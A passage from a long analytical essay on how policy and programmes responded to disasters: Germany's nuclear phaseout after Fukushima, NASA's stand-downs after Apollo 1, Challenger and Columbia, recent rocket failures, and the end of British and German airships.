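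France, Japan and South Korea lacked fuel of their own and kept building after 1986. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier abstract from the same research, reports a larger slowdown in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. Ukraine also fits this pattern, since it had mass anti-nuclear protests in 1989 but came to depend on its reactors for energy after independence, as The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* describes. Italy is the main exception, because it imported most of its energy but still closed its plants.

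Public opinion turned against nuclear power in some countries that did little in response. In Finland, positive views of nuclear power fell from 35% to 22% after Chernobyl, yet the country began building another reactor in 2005. In the United States, support fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, and the NRC did not close the country's reactors. Distrust has more effect when an official who answers to local voters can block a plant. Japanese governors could do that after Fukushima, much as New York's governor had at Shoreham.

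People can oppose new nuclear plants and still want to finish half-built ones. In 2017 South Korea's President Moon Jae-in paused work on two reactors and asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to continue. After weeks of study, nearly 60% voted to finish them, but a majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. Swiss voters had made a similar choice, refusing to set closing dates for their old plants and then banning new ones.

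Whether a country already had working reactors explains the most cases. Closing a working reactor costs money immediately, while a ban on new ones may cost nothing for decades. Italy got less than 5% of its electricity from nuclear power and could give it up easily. France, Sweden and Switzerland got far more and kept most of their reactors running. Japan, which got about 30%, seems to be an exception, but under its inspection rules someone had to act to reopen a reactor, while elsewhere a politician had to act to close one. Germany is harder to explain, because its 17 reactors supplied about a fifth of its electricity when its government decided, within months of Fukushima, to close them all.

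## Germany's nuclear phaseout

Germany closed its last three power reactors on 15 April 2023, twelve years after a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. No German reactor had had an accident on that scale. The law that parliament passed after Fukushima mostly restored a phaseout that it had adopted in 2002 and postponed in late 2010. The accident's apparent effect therefore depends heavily on whether the 2002 law or the 2010 law would otherwise have stayed in force.

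### From protest to the exit law of 2002

West German utilities expanded nuclear power quickly in the 1970s, and people near the chosen sites resisted. In 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied a building site at Wyhl, in the south-western state of Baden-Württemberg, and the utility never built the plant. Activists from this and other movements founded the Green party in 1980, and it entered the federal parliament, the Bundestag, in 1983.

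After fallout from Chernobyl reached much of the country, the Social Democrats, one of the two large parties, voted in August 1986 to abandon nuclear power within ten years. They had promoted it while in government until 1982. The Greens raised their share of the vote from 5.6% in 1983 to 8.3% in January 1987, but the governing Christian Democrats kept the reactors running. Utilities had begun building their last three reactors in 1982, four years before Chernobyl, so the accident didn't cause the lull in orders, though fear of another may have helped make it permanent.

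The Social Democrats and Greens won the 1998 election together and negotiated an exit with the utilities. Their law of April 2002 banned new plants and gave each existing reactor an allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of 32 years. A company could move some of this allowance from an old reactor to a newer one, and a reactor had to close when its allowance ran out. The law set no closing dates, but the allowances implied that the last reactor would stop in about 2022. The utilities accepted these terms because 32 years was long enough to recover the cost of a plant and make a reasonable profit.

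### The extension and its reversal

Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats, which took office in 2009, wanted reactors to run longer as a "bridging technology" until renewable energy could replace them. Its law took effect on 14 December 2010. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016*, the law let the reactors generate another 1,804 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours), almost twice what remained of their 2002 allowance and enough for about twelve more years per reactor. The law kept the ban on new plants. The Social Democrats and Greens promised to repeal the extension.

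The Fukushima accident happened three months later. Within days Merkel suspended the extension, a pause known as the moratorium, and eight of the oldest or most troubled reactors stayed off the grid for safety checks. About 250,000 people joined protests (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020, *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*). Merkel also appointed a 17-member Ethics Commission, which recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. On 30 June the Bundestag approved the phaseout with 513 of 600 votes, including those of the Greens.

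The new law took effect on 6 August 2011. It closed the eight idle reactors at once and gave the other nine fixed closing dates, the last at the end of 2022. One reactor shut on schedule in each of 2015, 2017 and 2019, and three more shut at the end of 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine and cut its gas deliveries, Chancellor Olaf Scholz let the last three, which utilities had started building in 1982, run until April 2023.

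### Why a distant accident moved policy so far

The Fukushima accident revealed no new fault in German reactors. The Constitutional Court noted that by 2016 almost everyone agreed on this, and that even the governing parties, in their 2011 bill, claimed only to have reassessed known risks. Merkel's government, which had accepted those risks in December 2010, rejected them in March 2011.

The change was smaller than it looks, because the exit had been law for more than eight years before the extension. The Court expected every reactor that remained open after August 2011 to use up its 2002 allowance before its closing date. The eight closed reactors lost about 131 TWh of their allowances, less than one year of national nuclear output before the accident. Compared with the 2010 law, however, the reactors lost more than a decade of production. If the Social Democrats and Greens had won the next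 election and kept their promise to repeal the extension, Germany would probably have left nuclear power at about the same time even without Fukushima.

Baden-Württemberg, which the Christian Democrats had governed for almost 58 years, also held a state election on 27 March 2011. Mondo's *Najluđi potez Angele Merkel*, a Montenegrin news article, relays the argument of a pro-nuclear book by Fritz Vahrenholt and Björn Peters that Merkel's real reason for the reversal was to take a campaign issue from the Greens before this election. The Greens still won a record share and went on to provide their first state premier. The election probably explains why Merkel acted within days, but it cannot explain why she went through with a permanent exit in the summer, after her party had lost. By then the Greens were also a direct threat to her in the next federal election, and few voters wanted the extension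 back. In a 2015 survey that Jarvis and colleagues cite, more than 81% of residents still favoured the phaseout.

The nuclear plants' owners resisted the phaseout less than one might expect. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the plants lost about $1.6 billion a year in operating profit, but the four companies that owned them also owned coal and gas plants, which earned more once the reactors were gone. A tax on nuclear fuel, introduced along with the extension of the reactors' operating lives, would also have taken much of the profit from running them longer.

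### What the closures cost

Jarvis and colleagues estimated how German power stations would have run from 2011 to 2017 if the ten reactors closed in those years had stayed open. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of plant output, demand, weather and prices, then used it to predict each plant's hourly output with and without the closures. A simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effect of the closures with the effects of changes in fuel prices, demand and the amount of wind and solar power.

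By one estimate, the closures removed 53.2 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal supplied 28.5 TWh of the replacement, net imports 10.2 TWh and gas 8.3 TWh. Wholesale prices were 3.9% higher, and carbon dioxide emissions rose by 36.3 million tonnes a year, or 13%.

Most of the cost they found came from air pollution. They calculated how much more sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot each coal or gas plant emitted, then used earlier estimates of the harm from emissions at each location to arrive at more than 1,100 extra deaths a year. Valued at $7.9 million each, these deaths cost $8.7 billion a year. Climate damage, at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, added $1.8 billion, and more expensive fuel and imports brought the total to about $12 billion a year.

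As a check, Jarvis and colleagues also estimated the cost of deaths using pollution monitors near the plants and European health studies, in which death rates were 7% higher for each extra 5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. The result was $4.3 billion a year, half the first figure. They call the two results remarkably consistent, which overstates the agreement, though the second method counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant and left out some pollutants, which may explain part of the gap.

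Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in the peer-reviewed version. They still concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation supports them. The 2020 version cites an estimate that Fukushima will cost Japan between $330 billion and $750 billion over forty years. At the higher figure, spending €3 billion a year to avoid such an accident would be justified only if the ten reactors together had at least about one chance in 220 of causing one each year. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents on that scale, which implies about one chance in 700 a year for ten reactors. This calculation leaves out the cost of storing waste, and an accident in densely populated Germany could cost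 more than Japan's.

Defenders of the phaseout argue that renewables replaced the reactors. Between 2010 and 2017, Germany's renewable capacity more than doubled, from 52.1 to 112.5 gigawatts, while coal generation stayed about the same, wholesale prices fell and net electricity exports rose from 3.5 to 33.5 TWh. But if the wind and solar farms would have been built anyway, they could have replaced coal instead if the reactors had stayed open.

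So the cost of the phaseout depends on whether the closures made Germany build renewables faster. The government did raise its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30% to 35% after deciding on the exit. Jarvis and colleagues tested this by assuming that, without the phaseout, renewables would have produced 30 TWh less in 2017, more than half of the average yearly loss of nuclear output. They regard this as an upper limit, because renewable producers received guaranteed prices whether or not the reactors closed. Earlier forecasting studies assumed no such effect, and they too expected fossil fuels to replace most of the lost output.

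The last closures affected prices much less. The Halle Institute for Economic Research (IWH) estimated in 2024 that wholesale prices from mid-April to December 2023 would have been 1% to 8% lower if the last three reactors had kept running. Berliner Zeitung's *Habecks Ex-Staatssekretär räumt ein* reports that the researchers considered the effect small because the three reactors produced little of the country's electricity, and that they did not calculate the net cost to the economy. Vahrenholt claims that keeping six reactors would have made electricity a third cheaper, according to *Jetzt räumt sogar Habecks Staatssekretär Vorteile der Kernkraft ein* in the right-wing weekly Junge Freiheit. That is hard to reconcile with the IWH estimate, which would reach at most 16% if doubled for twice as many reactors.

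Patrick Graichen, the senior economy ministry official responsible for energy in 2022, has since conceded that running the last reactors longer would have provided more electricity at fairly low cost. He would not call the exit a mistake, because he gives more weight to the risk of an accident. A 2022 email quoted in the press shows that officials knew continued operation would lower prices and make the grid safer.

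### The court rulings and the settlement

E.ON, RWE and Sweden's state-owned Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law. E.ON said it had lost €8 billion, according to DW's *German utilities win nuclear dispute* (2016). In December 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld most of the law. The judges ruled that the state had not expropriated the companies, because nobody had acquired their property. They also held that parliament could react to "heightened fears amongst the population" without new evidence of danger, since the choice to allow such a high-risk technology is largely political. But they warned that a change in public mood will often not justify a sudden reversal that destroys legally protected investments.

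This distinction determined what the companies were compensated for. Parliament could cancel the extra 1,804 TWh granted in 2010 without compensation, because the companies had done nothing to earn it and had had only three months to rely on it. But the 2002 allowances were part of a bargain in which the companies had accepted limits on their plants. RWE and Vattenfall no longer had enough open reactors to use up their allowances, so the Court ordered parliament to compensate them or let them use the remainder. It also required compensation for investments that companies had made in good faith because of the extension.

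Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but it never took effect. It needed the European Commission either to approve the payments or to give a binding statement that no approval was necessary, and Commission officials had sent only an informal opinion. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the case, *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the law would have been inadequate anyway because it made companies try to sell their unused allowances first, without knowing what terms they would have to accept.

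The government and the four owners signed a settlement on 25 March 2021, according to the Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021). Clean Energy Wire, a news service on German energy policy, puts the total at about €2.43 billion: €1,425 million for Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON. The rate for unused electricity was €33.22 per megawatt-hour, according to the environment ministry's summary of the talks, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*. At that rate, the cancelled extension would have cost taxpayers about €60 billion. In return for the payments, the companies dropped all their lawsuits, and Vattenfall dropped its international arbitration claim.

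### Where things stand in late 2026

Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, has called the exit a major strategic mistake, according to Newstream's Czech commentary *Jádro je mrtvé, ať žije jaderná fúze*. His coalition with the Social Democrats has not agreed to restart any reactor, and he has promoted research into nuclear fusion instead. CNA's *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代：不能再走回頭路* (2026) reports that the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) proposed a return to nuclear power in March 2026 and that veterans of the anti-nuclear movement opposed it.

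Small reactors are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Officials in economy minister Katherina Reiche's ministry reportedly think they are not ready for the market, according to ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026). In November, Reiche was planning to bring coal and oil plants out of reserve temporarily (*Reiche will Reserve-Kohlekraftwerke befristet zurückholen* (2026)). The same month, newspapers reported that the government wanted to take over E.ON and RWE's combined one-third stake in the uranium enrichment company Urenco. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* describes the motive as geostrategic, with possible military uses. RWE has repeatedly said it would like to sell.

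The owners of Germany's nuclear plants are taking them apart, including the three that closed in 2023. Workers at Stade, the first plant to close under the 2002 law, are still dismantling it more than twenty years later. The cooling towers at Philippsburg came down in 2020 and those at Gundremmingen in October 2025. There are plans for a large grid battery on the Philippsburg site.

In June 2026, a group of former plant managers and nuclear engineers told the government that restarting reactors was "technically feasible" (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). Vahrenholt cites a study by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group, which estimated that five reactors could run again after about four years for €8.5 billion, or €1.7 billion each. The state-owned bank LBBW estimated in May 2025 that restarting six would cost between €21 billion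 and €42 billion, at least twice as much per reactor. Both costs would rise as dismantling continues.

Even with the money, the Bundestag would have to change the Atomic Energy Act, which has ended the reactors' right to produce electricity, and a company would have to want to run them. The former operators have said in recent years that they do not. The AfD cannot change the law alone, and the other parties refuse to govern with it.

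## Spaceflight after Apollo 1, Challenger and Columbia

The United States kept sending astronauts into space after losing three crews, whereas Germany closed its reactors after an accident in another country. NASA, the US space agency, stopped crewed flights for 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, for 32 months after the Challenger accident of 1986 and for almost 30 months after the loss of Columbia in 2003. No outside regulator had certified these spacecraft. NASA ordered them from contractors, approved them and flew them, so the officials who decided whether a vehicle was ready also had a schedule to keep.

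### The fire on the launch pad

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in their Apollo capsule at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, about three weeks before their planned launch. The sealed cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and it contained many materials that barely burn in air but burn fiercely in those conditions.

The Apollo 1 fire probably started from an electrical arc near the floor. Pressure burst the cabin within 15 seconds of the crew's first report. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut, and even without a fire it took at least 90 seconds to open. Rescuers needed almost five minutes to get in. By then the crew had died from breathing toxic gases, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968).

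NASA had paid for research into oxygen fires. In 1964 a medical researcher, Emmanuel Roth, warned the agency that even supposedly flame-proof materials would burn in a pure-oxygen cabin, according to *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a chapter of a NASA history of the Apollo launch site. Yet nobody classified the countdown test as hazardous, and the first firemen arrived about nine minutes after the alarm. The Senate committee blamed complacency, which it traced to NASA's use of pure oxygen throughout the Mercury and Gemini programmes without such a disaster. Officials also believed they had removed everything that could start a fire. They had considered a quick-opening hatch but rejected it because it might open by accident in space.

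The Senate committee that investigated the Apollo 1 fire didn't name a deadline as a cause. But NASA's administrator, James Webb, told it that the redesigned capsule used some knowledge the agency had before the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". Webb came close to admitting haste, although he was describing design changes, not a skipped test. The committee also learned that a NASA review in December 1965 had found serious management problems at the capsule's maker, North American Aviation, and that NASA hadn't told Congress. Witnesses testified that those problems hadn't contributed to the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy were less sure, because the capsule was on the production line during the review.

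NASA's accident board never established exactly what started the Apollo 1 fire, but NASA could still make another much less likely, because a fire also needs fuel and oxygen. Investigators set a test fire that matched the real one almost to the second, according to a magazine report quoted in the NASA history *Moonport*. NASA then removed most of the flammable material, fitted a hatch that opened quickly, and classified every test in pure oxygen as hazardous. It later added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad, and no American crew has since sat on the pad in pure oxygen. The estimated cost of Apollo rose by $472 million, or about 2%, mostly because the programme would take longer.

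### Why Apollo still landed in 1969

Astronauts flew again on 11 October 1968, and the first Moon landing followed nine months later, on 20 July 1969. NASA had continued to fly rockets without crews during the stand-down. It flew the Saturn V, the rocket for the Moon missions, in November 1967, tested the lunar module, the craft that would land, in January 1968, and flew a second Saturn V that April. NASA had to make flights like these before it could put anyone aboard, and the lunar module was already behind schedule for reasons unrelated to the fire. Some of the 20 months between the fire and the next crewed flight would therefore have been needed before a landing even without the fire.

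The capsule was also easier to fix than the Comet airliner. NASA was already developing an improved version that included many of the changes the accident board wanted. In August 1968 managers saved more time by deciding to send Apollo 8 around the Moon that December without waiting for the lunar module.

Congress could have ended the programme after the fire, but the Senate committee recommended that NASA continue. It called the target of landing before 1970 essential to good management, though it put safety first. Brooke and Percy thought a later landing would be no disaster, but they too supported the goal. Congress gave NASA $511 million less than it had requested for 1968, but only $50 million of that cut came from Apollo. The Soviet Union lost a cosmonaut when Soyuz 1 crashed in April 1967, and did not fly another crew until October 1968.

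### Challenger and the flight rate

The Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, was a reusable winged spacecraft that launched with two solid-fuel boosters. Morton Thiokol built each booster in segments and sealed the joints with rubber rings called O-rings. At ignition, gas pressure bent the joints slightly open, and the rubber had to spring outwards to fill the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber springs back more slowly. On 28 January 1986, Challenger lifted off at about 36°F, and hot gas escaped through a joint in the right booster. The flame reached the main fuel tank, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

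The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

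The commission traced much of the trouble to the number of flights NASA was trying to make. President Reagan had declared the Shuttle the country's main launch vehicle in 1982, for both military and civilian payloads. NASA had once hoped to fly every week, and in 1985 it still expected to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985, and the commission concluded that even that rate had strained the system. Only 65% of the planned spare parts had arrived, so workers took 45 parts from other Shuttles to get Challenger ready. Astronauts' training time was shrinking because the two simulators could prepare crews for only 12 to 15 flights a year.

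NASA held Challenger's flight readiness review while the previous Shuttle was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors finished examining that Shuttle's boosters and found a damaged O-ring in one of the joints. Because of this timetable, NASA made its formal decision without a known check, the examination of the last flight's hardware, which makes Challenger a clearer case of rushing than Apollo 1. The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch that day. But Congress and the White House had both wanted frequent, cheap flights, and that expectation shaped the schedule.

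Astronauts flew again on 29 September 1988. NASA had redesigned the joints with a third O-ring and heaters, and had given crews a way to bail out in gliding flight. It allotted more than $75 million to safety improvements for the Centaur, a rocket stage meant to ride in the Shuttle's cargo bay, then cancelled its use on the Shuttle. Endeavour, Challenger's replacement, cost about $1.7 billion and first flew in 1992.

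The Shuttle also permanently lost many of its customers. In August 1986 Reagan ended its role in commercial satellite launches. The Air Force went back to disposable rockets and mothballed a Shuttle launch site in California that had cost billions of dollars. The government had been phasing out its disposable rockets to make way for the Shuttle, and two of them, a Titan and a Delta, failed within four months of Challenger. Many commercial customers went to Europe's Ariane rocket, although it was also out of service for more than a year from May 1986.

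The Shuttle never flew more than eight times in a year after Challenger. NASA had aimed for 24, but the Rogers Commission doubted that it could have managed even the 15 flights planned for 1986, so the difference should not be attributed to the backlash.

### Columbia and the end of the Shuttle

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam weighing about 1.7 pounds fell off the fuel tank and punched a hole in the heat-resistant panels along the front edge of the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing and the spacecraft broke up over Texas, killing all seven astronauts.

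Foam was not supposed to come off the tank, but it had done so on most flights for which NASA had good photographs. Each safe landing made the damage seem more like a routine maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had studied the decision to launch Challenger, called this kind of acceptance the normalization of deviance. In October 2002 a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster, and managers let flights continue. During Columbia's last mission, engineers asked for images of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers did not pursue the request.

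In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board again found schedule pressure. NASA had promised to complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004 and sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. The board concluded that the deadline had begun to influence decisions, including how managers treated the October foam strike.

Discovery returned to space on 26 July 2005, after NASA had spent more than $1 billion on a modified tank, new cameras and ways to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit. Another large piece of foam came off during that launch. It missed the spacecraft, but NASA waited almost a year before the next flight.

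By then President George W. Bush had announced, in January 2004, that the Shuttle would finish the space station and retire in 2010. The investigation board had said that NASA would need to recertify the whole vehicle to fly it beyond that year, which would have been slow and expensive. The last Shuttle flew in July 2011. American astronauts did not launch from their own country again until May 2020, a gap longer than the three stand-downs combined, and in the meantime NASA bought seats on Russian Soyuz spacecraft.

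The Columbia accident set the Shuttle's retirement date, but it explains only part of the gap in US crewed launches that followed. The Shuttle was old and had always cost far more than promised, and NASA had already given up on one planned replacement in 2001. Later replacements ran late, partly for lack of money.

The hardware changes lasted longer than the changes in management. The booster joints redesigned after Challenger stayed in use until the Shuttle's last flight. After the Apollo fire, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which was still advising NASA in the 2020s, and the agency set up its own flight safety office. NASA strengthened its safety organisation again after Challenger. Yet the Columbia board found that safety staff were funded by the programmes they were supposed to check, and it compared the agency's mistakes with those of 1986. A strict regulatory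 ratchet would have prevented NASA from slipping back in this way.

### Why recent rockets return sooner

Private companies now launch most American rockets under licences from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When a flight goes wrong, the company usually investigates under FAA oversight. The rocket can fly again once the agency decides the fault doesn't endanger the public, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA update grounds SpaceX Starship labeling failed booster landing as ‘mishap’*. This standard is much easier to meet than showing that a crew will survive.

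In July 2024 the upper stage of a Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket, leaked liquid oxygen through a cracked sensor line, and 20 satellites were lost. SpaceX removed the line, which it did not need, and resumed flights about two weeks later. In February 2026 another upper stage failed to fire its engine for a controlled descent, and the FAA cleared the rocket after four days (Wall 2026, *SpaceX's next astronaut launch for NASA is officially on for Feb. 13*).

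| Vehicle | Failure | Outcome | Time until next flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | January 1967 | Three deaths | 20 months |
| Shuttle | January 1986 | Seven deaths | 32 months |
| Shuttle | February 2003 | Seven deaths | Almost 30 months |
| Falcon 9 | June 2015 | Cargo lost | Almost 6 months |
| Falcon 9 | September 2016 | Satellite lost, launch pad damaged | 4½ months |
| Soyuz | October 2018 | Crew escaped unhurt | Under 2 months to next crewed flight |
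| Falcon 9 | July 2024 | Satellites lost | About 2 weeks |
| Vulcan | February 2026 | Booster nozzle failed, payload reached orbit | 9 months |
| New Glenn | May 2026 | Rocket exploded on the pad | 7 months or more expected |

Frequent flights probably help a rocket return to service much sooner after a failure. Falcon 9 launched 165 times in 2025 (Wall, *SpaceX grounds its Falcon 9 rocket after a problem*, 2026), so engineers have plenty of data from normal flights to compare with a bad one, and every idle week is expensive. The same rocket took months to return in 2015 and 2016, when it flew fewer than ten times a year. Those failures were also harder to diagnose, so the number of flights may not explain the whole difference.

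How long a rocket stays grounded after a failure seems to depend more on whether anyone died than on whether it carries a crew, because a fatal accident leads investigators to examine the whole organisation as well as the broken part. United Launch Alliance's Vulcan has never carried people and was still out of service for nine months. Falcon 9 does carry astronauts, and the FAA cleared it in February 2026, a week before a crewed launch. The Soyuz failure of 2018 happened with two people aboard, but their escape system worked, investigators soon found a damaged sensor, and the next crew flew that December.

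Finding the cause quickly does not guarantee a short stoppage either. Two weeks after Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, dipped O-ring material in iced water at a public hearing to show that it stopped springing back. The redesign and testing still took more than two years. Blue Origin traced the explosion of its New Glenn rocket on 28 May 2026 to an oxygen valve in one engine and announced a small modification in August, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026). But the blast had damaged the company's only orbital launch pad. Engadget's *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027* (2026) reports that slow repairs have pushed the next launch back to January 2027. In both cases, the size of the repair seems to explain the length of the stoppage better than the speed of the diagnosis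 does.

Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, shows how quickly a test vehicle can return to flight without a long record of success. On 22 May 2026 its booster came down out of control in the Gulf of Mexico, and the FAA closed its review on 13 July (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX's next test flight*, 2026). Nobody was hurt, and SpaceX had expected to lose the booster anyway because the plan was to bring it down in the sea.

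Vulcan's return went worse. In August 2026 ULA said Vulcan would not fly again until it had found the root cause of the nozzle failure, the second of its kind. In October it named only "several potential contributors", which it had dealt with by improving the nozzle. It said testing would continue alongside the next flight (Spaceflight Now, *United Launch Alliance announces mid-November return to flight for Vulcan rocket*, 2026). The Comet returned to service in 1954 on similar reasoning. On 15 November Vulcan lost 40 Amazon internet satellites, though apparently not because of the nozzles. ULA traced the failure to an inadequate supply of propellant to the main engines but had not yet found out why that happened (Wall, *ULA traces Vulcan Centaur rocket failure to 'inadequate fuel supply'*, 2026).

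Smith (2026) notes in *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails* that the US Space Force had already moved several launches from Vulcan to SpaceX. Customers had no such ready substitute in 1986 because the government had planned to put almost everything on the Shuttle. There are fewer alternatives now than there appear to be, however, because Vulcan and New Glenn use versions of the same Blue Origin engine. If the November failure started in that engine, both rockets could need the same repair.

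## Airships, Concorde and Cruise robotaxis

NASA flew astronauts again after each of its three fatal accidents because Congress kept funding it. Rigid airships, the Concorde airliner and Cruise robotaxis had weaker support. Each was gone within a few years of a notorious accident, but each was already in trouble beforehand, so the accident was only part of the cause.

### R101 and the minister's timetable

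A rigid airship had a metal skeleton covered in fabric, with bags of light gas inside to lift it. In the 1920s it looked like the best way to cross oceans by air. Aeroplanes could fly only 300 to 500 miles at a stretch, according to *The R.101 story* (Davison, 2015), and by 1927 over a hundred people had crossed the Atlantic by airship. In 1924 the British government decided to build two prototype airships to connect its empire. A subsidiary of the engineering firm Vickers built R100. The Air Ministry's works at Cardington, near Bedford, built R101, so the ministry was designing, flying and certifying the same machine.

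In 1921 the airship R38 broke up over the Humber during hurried trials. The inquiry led to much stricter strength rules, which added more weight to R101 than anyone had foreseen. R101's diesel engines also added weight, but the ministry preferred them because petrol vapour was dangerous in hot countries. When R101 first flew in October 1929, it could carry about 35 tons of fuel, people and stores, which wasn't enough to reach India. Its designers had planned for about 60.

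R101's engineers loosened the wiring around the gasbags so they could hold more hydrogen, and later added a section to the middle of the ship. The loosened bags rubbed against the girders and developed holes, so workers padded the projecting parts. The stricter rules gave R101 a stronger frame but also contributed to the leaks in its gasbags.

In July 1930 F. W. McWade, the government inspector at Cardington, refused to recommend a new permit to fly for the airship R101 because its gasbags were rubbing against the girders. His superior knew little about airships, so he consulted the director of the airship programme, who reassured him, and the matter went no further. The final trial, on 1 October, was supposed to last 24 hours and include a full-speed run, but an oil cooler failed and the ship came back after about 17 hours without making the run. Sir Sefton Brancker, the head of civil aviation,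 issued the certificate of airworthiness the next day, as the Daily Telegraph of Napier, New Zealand (1930) reported. He had earlier urged more testing. McWade later told the inquiry that the padding had been satisfactory by then but the bags were still pressing on the girders, and that he would not have granted the certificate, according to the Hokitika Guardian's *R101 Enquiry* (1930).

Lord Thomson, the air minister, wanted to fly to India and be back in time to tell an imperial conference in London about it. He had promised in 1929 that nobody would put pressure on the technical staff. R101 left on the evening of 4 October 1930 in worsening weather, with Thomson and Brancker aboard. Hugh Dowding, a senior Air Ministry officer, told the inquiry that he had instructed the programme's director to make the missing full-speed run on the way, but the director's widow said Dowding had only suggested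 it.

Shortly after two in the morning, R101 dived twice and hit the ground near Beauvais in northern France. It landed quite gently, but the hydrogen caught fire and 48 of the 54 people aboard died. The inquiry blamed a sudden loss of gas from the forward bags, probably after the outer cover tore. Leaking valves alone can't explain the crash. Cardington's engineers calculated that the valves could have reduced lift by at most about 8 tons, and the National Physical Laboratory thought it would take a loss of 13 tons to cause a dive the crew couldn't stop. The most likely place for the tear was a part of the cover that workers had not replaced that summer.

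R101 was rushed, because officials left out a known check to meet a date. The full-speed run might not have exposed the weakness, since the weather on 1 October was calm. A long flight in rough weather would have been a better test. Waiting a day for the storm to pass might have saved the ship on that occasion. The published report blamed nobody, but John Moore-Brabazon, one of the inquiry's two assessors, privately put "subordination of technical problems to political pressure" at the top of his list of causes.

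### What the crash ended in Britain

The government had spent or committed £2.35 million on airships, and it didn't abandon them at once. In his 1931 *Statement by the Prime Minister*, Ramsay MacDonald told the House of Commons that airships had "neither proved a failure nor achieved an assured success". He proposed keeping R100, which had flown to Canada and back in 1930, as a flying laboratory at a cost of up to £140,000 a year. The committee looking for savings preferred to keep only a small office, at a cost of about £20,000. That August, during a financial crisis, the cabinet abandoned airships, and R100 was scrapped.

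The immediate reason for cutting the programme was money, but the accident had made that decision much easier. The crash in France had killed almost all of Britain's leading airship engineers and officers. MacDonald warned that if the remaining staff dispersed, the country would have to start from the beginning.

It is less clear how long British airships would have lasted without the crash. Davison quotes the aviation administrator Peter Masefield, who said the finance officer responsible, Henry Self, had told him that money for a successor, R102, was about to be allocated. But R101's chief designer had conceded in January 1930 that an airship of that size couldn't carry 100 passengers to the East all year round, so the next one would have had to be bigger and more expensive, during a depression. Germany and the United States continued their airship programmes after the crash.

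### Hindenburg, helium and the aeroplane

The German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey, on 6 May 1937. The accident killed 35 of the 97 people aboard and one man on the ground. The cause is still disputed, though the usual explanation is that a spark ignited leaked hydrogen. *Hindenburg* had crossed the Atlantic more than 30 times in its first season, and its builders had accepted the well-known danger of using hydrogen. There is no good evidence that anyone skipped a check to meet a deadline.

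They had wanted helium, which doesn't burn. The United States produced nearly all of the world's supply and had restricted exports since 1925. After the fire, Congress relaxed the law, and Germany arranged to buy helium for *Hindenburg*'s sister ship, the second *Graf Zeppelin*. Then Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, and Harold Ickes, the US interior secretary, refused to allow the export. The new ship flew 30 times on hydrogen in 1938 and 1939 but never carried a paying passenger. The German government scrapped it for its metal in 1940.

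The fire ended passenger flights on hydrogen almost immediately. The first *Graf Zeppelin*, which had flown over a million miles without killing a passenger, was on its way back from Brazil when *Hindenburg* burned, and it never carried passengers again after that trip. They were the only two passenger airships crossing the ocean, and the same company ran both.

With helium, the airship would probably have lasted a few more years, but it would still have been vulnerable to the weather. The US Navy filled its rigid airships with helium and lost *Akron* in a storm in 1933, with 73 deaths, and *Macon* in 1935. In June 1939, Pan American's flying boats began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in about a day, compared with two or three for *Hindenburg*. The war then produced large long-range aeroplanes and the paved runways they needed. An airship that carried a few dozen people at 80 miles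 an hour couldn't have competed with them for long, so the fire probably brought the end of airship travel forward by less than ten years.

### Concorde's return and retirement

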